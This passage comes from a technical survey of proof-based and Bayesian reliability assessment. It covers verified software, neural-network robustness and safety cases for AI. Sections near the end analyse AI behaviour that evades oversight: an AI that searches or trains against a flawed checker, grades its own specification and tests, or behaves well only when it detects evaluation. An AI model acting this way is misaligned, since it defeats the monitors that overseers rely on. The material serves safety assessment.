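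The two figures are not directly comparable. The 13% includes errors that a reader could find by comparing each file with its paper, whereas Rushby's figure is for the doubt that remains after engineers have thoroughly challenged a specification. But the mathematicians had a written theorem to check against, while engineers often have only a prose requirement, which may itself be incomplete.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that proofs have become easier to produce, so the bottleneck is now specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification services, but the evidence supports them. "The program does not crash" is easy to state formally but leaves out nearly everything a safety assessor cares about. A reactor shutdown program could satisfy it and never shut down the reactor. Claude proved that the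 Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard, which is a much stronger result than proving that it does not crash, because the standard describes correct behaviour.

Automatic retrying creates another risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 invalid proofs exploits a flaw in the checker. A team that submits 100 invalid proofs has a 0.1% chance of getting one accepted, whereas an AI that submits a million is almost certain to. Fonseca and colleagues had already warned that tool faults matter more if the programmer is an adversary, and a program that keeps retrying can have the same effect without any hostile intent. Using several independent checkers greatly reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if the theorem itself is wrong, because they all check the same statement.

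Making proofs easier to produce could also help engineers find gaps in a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a program at random and checks whether it still passes verification. In three IronFleet functions, the tool took on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to disable the safeguard against repeated requests without failing verification. Each attempt requires a new verification, so the method becomes more practical as proofs take less effort. The proportion of harmful changes that pass would give an assessor some data on how complete the specification is, which has so far been a matter of judgement.

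### How many clean products a claim needs

With enough verified products, an assessor could estimate pnp by counting. The formula is the one for failure-free testing, with products in place of demands. For 95% confidence that pnp is below q, the number k of comparable products that examiners have checked without finding a fault must satisfy

k ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q), or about 3/q.

The formula assumes that the products are independent and that examiners always find the fault in a faulty one. If they find it only with probability d, a product looks clean with probability 1 − qd, so qd replaces q in the formula.

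| Claim about pnp | Clean products needed if examiners find every faulty product | If they find half | If they find one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻¹ | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| Below 10⁻² | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| Below 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |
| Below 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 59,914 | 299,572 |

The seL4 cache fault shows why d may be well below 1. The two-level model of similar products, described earlier, has the same weakness because its results depend on an upper bound for how often faulty products appear fault-free.

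If none of Claude's 123 libraries ever shows a crash of the kind its proof excludes, the formula gives 95% confidence in a pnp below 2.4%. This figure generously assumes that examiners would find every fault, and it would cover only crashes. The libraries also share a model of the processor and operating system. An error in that model could invalidate many of the proofs at once, and the 123 libraries provide little more evidence about such an error than one library would.

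### What the data support

The studies cover five verified products: CompCert, IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar and seL4. None had a known fault in its verified code, apart from errors in the specifications and models behind the proofs. With no other known faults in the verified code of five products, we can be 95% confident only that pnp is below 45%. The record is therefore consistent with a pnp of 10⁻² but doesn't demonstrate it.

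The record is worse for whole products. All of the five except IronFleet had faults that could make the running system crash or produce wrong results. This would be very hard to reconcile with a pnp of 10⁻² for a comparable whole product. A simple safety monitor should do better because it needs less surrounding code, and IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, had no shim-layer bugs. Testing can also concentrate on the remaining unverified code. The toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built for this purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

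Now that AI can produce hundreds of proofs, enough data could be collected to support a pnp of 10⁻², but somebody would still have to examine the verified products for years and record what they find. A pnp of 10⁻⁴ would need about 30,000 comparable products, and Rushby's 10⁻⁵ for the verification tools about 300,000, so both figures will probably remain judgements.

In Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel example, channel A has a mean pfd of 10⁻³, the chance of a common fault is 10⁻⁵ and channel B has a pnp of 10⁻², so the system's pfd is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. If an assessor instead starts by treating every value of pnp as equally likely and learns only that five verified products were clean, the mean pnp is 1/7 and the limit rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, even if B has no unverified code. Adding B still makes the system about seven times better than A alone, but the rest of the claimed fiftyfold improvement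 comes from the assessor's judgement.

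## Joining proofs and probabilities in the assessment of AI systems, 2020–2026

Each of the five verified programs had a specification that its developers could prove it against. Nobody can write one for a neural network that recognises traffic lights in camera images, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a red light. The network learns from labelled examples instead, and it usually misclassifies some new images, so a claim that it will never fail is rarely believable. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker evidence that can still support a Bayesian calculation.

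### Perfection for a network that makes mistakes

In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) proposed applying conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to neural networks. They treated each input as a demand, so that the network's error rate in use is its probability of failure on demand (pfd), and split this error into three parts. The *Bayes error* is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, for instance because people disagree about what an image shows. The *approximation error* comes from choosing a type of network that cannot match that classifier. The *estimation error* comes from training that fails to find the best network of the chosen type.

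Developers can in principle reduce the approximation and estimation errors to zero, and Zhao and colleagues compare this goal to the possible perfection of conventional software. The comparison is loose, because a network with neither error could still fail. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is so ambiguous that any classifier would misclassify it. An assessor who is 90% confident that both errors are zero can then count on only a 33% chance that the network will classify the next 1,000 images correctly. With 90% confidence in true perfection, the chance would be at least 90% for any number of images. Confidence that both errors are zero would also be hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues point to research on finding globally optimal networks, but a network that is optimal on its training data can still misclassify new images.

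Their other, more practical source of prior belief is proof that a network is *robust*. A network is robust around an image if no small change to the image alters the network's output, and verification tools can sometimes prove this for a given image and size of change. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line, where a tool has proved that the output stays the same within an interval around each correctly classified input. If these intervals cover all but a fraction ε of the line, and every point on the line is equally likely to occur, the pfd is at most ε. The tool might be faulty, or a neighbouring input might really belong to a different class, so the assessor claims only a confidence θ that the pfd is no higher than ε.

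That is exactly the kind of statement CBI needs, and the calculations for driverless vehicles started from one like it. But the loss of perfection is costly when the assessor looks further ahead:

| Prior belief (90% confidence) | Chance of getting the next 1,000 inputs right, after 1,000 correct | Chance of getting the next 100,000 right |
|---|---|---|
| The pfd is zero | At least 97% | At least 90% |
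| The pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ | At least 88% | Practically no guarantee |

Zhao and colleagues do not settle how an assessor should estimate θ. They suggest using expert judgement and statistics on how often verification tools go wrong, but the searches for faults in verified software have so far produced few such statistics.

### Weighting robustness by use

A camera image has far too many possible variations for verified regions to cover most of them, and some variations matter much more than others because they occur more often. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, therefore divide the possible inputs into small cells and weight each cell by how often real inputs fall into it. If qᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the chance that the network misclassifies a random input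 from that cell, then

pfd = Σ qᵢ λᵢ.

This is the original definition of a pfd with cells in place of single demands.

Each cell must be small enough to contain only one correct answer. Earlier researchers had found that, in several image collections, images of different classes are always at least a certain distance apart, so Zhao and colleagues estimate that distance from the data and make the cells smaller than that. They estimate each qᵢ by placing a smooth bump over every recorded input and adding up the bumps. To estimate λᵢ, they draw random inputs from the cell and count the network's mistakes, taking the correct answer from any labelled example in the cell. If the cell has no labelled examples, they use the network's most common answer, and if it has examples of different classes, they assume that the network always fails there.

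They tested the method on a challenge from the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to classify points that could stand for red and green signals. The points lie on a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. They also tried two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs).

| Task | Error on the test set | Average error over cells, unweighted | Estimated pfd, weighted by use |
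|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 0.018 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| MNIST | 0.024 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.085 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

In the Siemens case, weighting raises the estimate because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where many of the points lie. For the photographs, the estimate is almost three times the test error because small random changes to an image often alter the network's answer.

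The Siemens result is less reassuring than it looks. The method assumes that the recorded data represent real use. If the test set does too, the network's error rate on that set is a direct estimate of the pfd, yet the method's weighted estimate is only about a quarter as high. The majority vote may explain part of the difference. If a network is wrong throughout an unlabelled cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and is taken as correct, so the cell counts as free of errors. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such cells would need another method, such as asking people to label them.

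The published margin of error also needs correcting. Zhao and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.0049 with 97.5% confidence, almost the same as the estimate. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. They report a variance of 4 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.002, so the limit should be 0.0088. They appear to have added 1.96 times the variance instead, unless the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations.

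Inputs with many dimensions also produce too many cells to check. Dividing each side into 250 parts gives 62,500 cells in two dimensions but about 10²⁴ in ten, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers before estimating how often it occurs, and check only the most frequent cells. For CIFAR10 they checked 23,000 cells at nearly seven seconds each, or about 43 hours of computing.

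Zhao and colleagues intend the weighted sum as a source of prior beliefs for CBI. In their earlier work on vehicles, they had assumed such beliefs without saying where an assessor could get them. But pfds of several per cent are a poor starting point, because they make a long run without failures very unlikely, and CBI is most useful when there are no failures. The weighted sum is not itself a CBI calculation, since it treats the estimates for different cells as independent and uses a normal distribution for the total.

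### From the network to the vehicle

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. Because a misclassification is dangerous only if it leads to harm, they traced how one could cause erratic navigation and then the loss of a safe distance from a pipeline. They then used a fault tree, which combines the probabilities of component failures, to convert a target for the vehicle into a target for its network. They wanted to base the vehicle's target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but found too little data on how well people do the job.

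They also assessed a small wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training on deliberately disturbed images usually makes a network more robust, but it reduced this robot's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that an assessment of robustness alone would have missed. They warn that so large a loss can make the network less reliable overall.

A single pfd can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose a camera system fails on one demand in 100 in rain and one in 10,000 in dry weather. If it rains 5% of the time, the system's pfd is 6 × 10⁻⁴. Where it rains half the time, the same system's pfd is 5 × 10⁻³, more than eight times as high. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore keeps a separate record for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day. New observations update only the records for conditions they may have come from, and the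 method reports which combinations still have little data. It combines the records into an overall figure using an estimate of how often each combination occurs.

This handles a changing operational profile much better than one pooled figure does, but it is not conservative in the sense of CBI. The usual setting adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. With neutral starting assumptions, this amounts to a uniform prior, which can make a clean record look like stronger evidence than it is.

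### Proof and probability for general-purpose AI

A network that classifies signs performs one task, and each input has a correct answer. General-purpose systems such as large language models write text and code, and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Some proposals for making these systems safe also rely on proofs or Bayesian probabilities. The proposals resemble the methods developed at City and SRI but are not applications of them.

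In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. As with conventional software, even a flawless proof can fail to prevent harm if the model or the specification is wrong. An assessor would need a probability that either is wrong, which would be the counterpart of the probability of imperfection (pnp). Bloomfield and Rushby consider the approach speculative in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024).

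Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that forms theories about the world but does not act on it. According to *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026), it would answer a question with several possible answers and their probabilities. It could therefore estimate the risk of an action that another AI suggests, and act as a guardrail. This is Bayesian inference, but not CBI. If the system gives 99% probability to a theory in which an action causes harm once in a million times, and 1% to a theory in which it causes harm one time in ten, the average risk is about 10⁻³. CBI would use only the 99% confidence in 10⁻⁶, assume that the remaining 1% means certain harm, and give about 10⁻². The average depends on the AI having considered the right theory of how the action could be dangerous and estimated that danger correctly.

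Worden is sceptical that testing can justify trust in a large neural network at all, and gives the example of a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but any untested entry might be wrong. Worden argues that Bayes' rule does not solve the problem, because the prior probability that the whole table is correct might be tiny. The main obstacle, however, is that a table might have a few wrong entries that tests hardly ever reach. If every faulty table instead gave wrong answers at least 1% of the time, about 2,520 correct answers would raise the probability of perfection from one in a billion to 99%. The possibility of rare errors rules out a confident claim of perfection, but not a claim about the pfd. If the 120 questions were a random sample from real use, passing them would support a pfd below 3.8% with 99% confidence,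 regardless of how the program works internally.

AI companies and regulators increasingly use safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why classical safety cases do not fit AI. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. There is often no agreed correct answer to test against, so a typical argument is that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Safety arguments for AI tend to be statistical or comparative rather than deductive. Arguing that the AI is no worse resembles the reasoning about replacing one version of a program with another. In that case, the researchers at City asked assessors to state their confidence in the improvement. But the older system was often never assessed, so even complete confidence in the comparison would not establish that the AI is safe.

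The 2020 framework for neural networks uses CBI the most directly of all this work, applying the published theorems to robustness evidence and operating data. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend both CBI and probabilities of perfection for assuring AI systems, and propose "possibly perfect" guards around AI components. Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI only loosely resemble these methods.

### An AI whose outputs pass through a checker

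The most direct way to apply the two-channel results is to leave the AI unverified and verify a small component that checks its outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for this kind of design. They say engineers should pursue the safe use of AI rather than safe AI, treat AI components as untrusted black boxes, and guard them while they run.

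As an invented example, suppose an AI plans the operation of a chemical plant. A small, formally verified checker rejects any plan that would take the pressure in a vessel above its safe limit. In tests without the checker, the AI proposes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 demands, so pA is 10⁻³. The assessor puts the checker's pnp at 10⁻². A dangerous plan gets through only if the checker is imperfect, and if that is independent of the AI's failures, the probability is at most

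10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per demand.

For a reactor, independence was believable because the reactor's condition on a given day has nothing to do with whether the backup's developers made a mistake. An AI may break this link without any hostile intent. Suppose it generates many plans on each demand and submits the most productive one that the checker accepts. Dangerous plans are often the most productive, since higher pressure speeds up the reaction. A sound checker still rejects them all. But if the checker has a flaw that lets them through, the search will select one whenever it generates one:

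| Plans generated per demand | Chance that at least one is dangerous | Probability that a dangerous plan gets through, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 0.010 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 0.095 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 6.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | Nearly 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

In the last row, the AI almost always exploits a flaw if there is one, so the only protection left is the 99% chance that the checker has none. The same can happen if developers train the AI by rewarding it for plans that pass, because this also rewards any dangerous plan the checker misses.

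The 10⁻³ in the calculation applies to single plans, and in the lower rows it is no longer the AI's failure probability on a demand. If it were, the result could not exceed 10⁻³, because the AI and the checker cannot both fail more often than the AI fails. An assessor can account for the search by testing all of it without a checker. With 1,000 plans per demand, pA would be 0.63, and it would again be valid to multiply by the checker's pnp. Training against the checker is harder to account for, because the AI may have learned to produce plans that fit one particular flaw. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that nobody can validate an assumption that two components fail independently. In this example, a cautious assessor would claim only 10⁻² unless the developers can show that the AI has neither trained nor searched against the checker.

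### When the same AI writes the specification

AI systems can now write proofs that would take people years, so a company might also ask the planning AI to specify and verify its own checker. Suppose the vessel's limit is 10 bar, but the AI reads 12 bar from an outdated drawing. It writes a specification that forbids pressures above 12 bar, proves that the checker enforces it, and proposes a plan that reaches 11.5 bar. The proof is valid, but the checker accepts the plan and the vessel may burst.

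This is a common cause of failure, so Littlewood and Rushby's term C has to allow for it:

| Chance of a misunderstanding shared by the AI and the specification (C) | C + (1 − C) × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

The first row uses the limit that the British nuclear industry set for common-cause faults in systems that people specify and review. Nobody has comparable experience with specifications written by AI. The closest evidence is that 13% of OpenAI's machine-checked files did not state the accompanying paper's theorem. If C were anywhere near 13%, the checker's proof would be almost irrelevant.

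The figure in the last row is ten times worse than the AI's own 10⁻³ because the formula assumes that a shared misunderstanding makes the AI fail on every demand. Tests would normally expose such an AI at once, but not if it grades them itself. The engineers should therefore write the specification themselves, using the limit in the plant's safety case. A pressure limit takes only one line to specify. Using a second AI would help less, because the coding agents in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment often made the same geometric mistake.

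### Failures, users and updates

Even pA, the measured part of the calculation, depends on conditions that are easier to meet for a shutdown system than for a general-purpose AI. The assessor must first be able to recognise a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that correctness is hard to specify and check for a language model working as an assistant or programmer. If the judges notice only half of all failures, 4,603 demands with no observed failure support a pfd of 2 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻³, which is tolerable. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, such as a subtle security hole in a program, no number of tests can limit how often it happens. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) starts with the more basic question of what the system is. A model that can browse the web and run programs has no obvious boundary, so it may be unclear whose failures to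 count.

The operational profile of a general-purpose model also keeps changing, because people find new uses for it every week and some deliberately look for inputs that make it misbehave. A pfd of one in a million means little once somebody has found a failing input and can send it repeatedly. A perfect checker has no failing inputs, so the presence of attackers makes a probability of perfection more useful.

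The system also has to stay the same. Lee and colleagues note that many products depend on a model that another company owns and may update without notice. After an update, the old test results are evidence about a different system. Rerunning the tests can be quick, since a service that handles a million requests a day receives the 46,050 demands needed for a pfd of 10⁻⁴ in little more than an hour. Most of the effort is in judging that many answers reliably. Daniels and Tudor's objection about accumulated state applies to tasks that last for hours, since an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Treating the whole task as one demand with a known starting state solves this in principle, but leaves far fewer demands to count.

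### Models that notice they are in a test

A reactor's protection program usually cannot tell whether its readings come from a reactor or a simulator, and it would do the same thing in either case. Language models can sometimes tell whether they are being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a model considers that it might be under evaluation in 96% of its tests.

The figure would make it hard to treat the tests as a random sample of real use, although a model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may not believe it, and may behave as usual even if it does. A cautious assessor might count only the tests in which the model did not raise the possibility. That would leave about 184 of the 4,603 clean tests, which support a failure probability below 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Even this bound may be too optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

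More tests of the same kind can raise an assessor's confidence only up to a limit. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a model is safe in use, and the other 10% is divided equally between models that would reveal their danger in tests and models that would behave well in every test but not in use. A long clean record rules out the first kind and raises the assessor's confidence to 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or 94.7%. More tests cannot raise it further, because the second kind passes them all. Salako and Zhao found the same kind of ceiling for tests that might be perfectly correlated. To raise the ceiling, the assessor needs different evidence, such as records from real use or tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

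### Arguing from what a model cannot do

Some safety cases for highly capable models are arguments that the model is unable to cause a particular kind of harm. Lee and colleagues' template for making this argument about cyberattacks relies on evaluations of the model's abilities. Developers have to test for these abilities because they cannot derive them from the model's design.

The argument is weak if the evaluation often misses dangerous abilities. Suppose that an evaluation finds no dangerous ability 95% of the time when there is none, and 70% of the time when there is one. An assessor who was 80% confident beforehand that the model had no such ability should be only 84% confident after a clean result. Measuring the evaluation's two real rates would require testing it on models with known abilities.

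An AI system's limited ability serves as a fallback argument, like the one that limits an aircraft's risk if the main claim about it is wrong. The aircraft's fallback stays valid while experience accumulates and gradually makes it unnecessary, but the AI fallback weakens with each more capable model, so the argument about alignment or safeguards must strengthen just as quickly.

### Where the methods could carry over

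Advocates of using these methods for AI can point out that a checker needs no theory of how the AI works. A pA of 10⁻² takes only about 460 clean demands to support, and a possibly perfect checker could turn it into a system pfd of 10⁻⁴. When the AI changes, engineers have to measure pA again, but the checker's proof remains valid. The proof also holds under any operational profile and against any attacker, while measurements of the AI are least reliable when the profile changes or the system is attacked. Because AI can now write proofs cheaply, many more checkers could have one.

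This argument is convincing for AI that controls pressure, speed, dose or anything else with a limit that engineers can write down. It applies much less well to a system that gives advice, does research or negotiates with people. Worden argues that a guardrail for such a system would have to predict effects on human society as well as on the physical world. A program that could do this would be large and depend on many debatable assumptions, so nobody could give it a high probability of perfection. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking many AI outputs will probably take more AI, and ask for checkers that are diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. But an AI checker has a failure probability on each demand, and it may miss the same outputs that the first AI got wrong. The assessor then again faces Eckhardt and Lee's problem of demands that are difficult for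 both channels.

Proof can cover only part of the assessment of an AI-written program. A checker can confirm a proof that the program never writes outside its own memory, and an assessor can reasonably ask how likely that proof is to be misleading. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmless program, so judging whether a program is harmless still depends on tests and on people reading the code.
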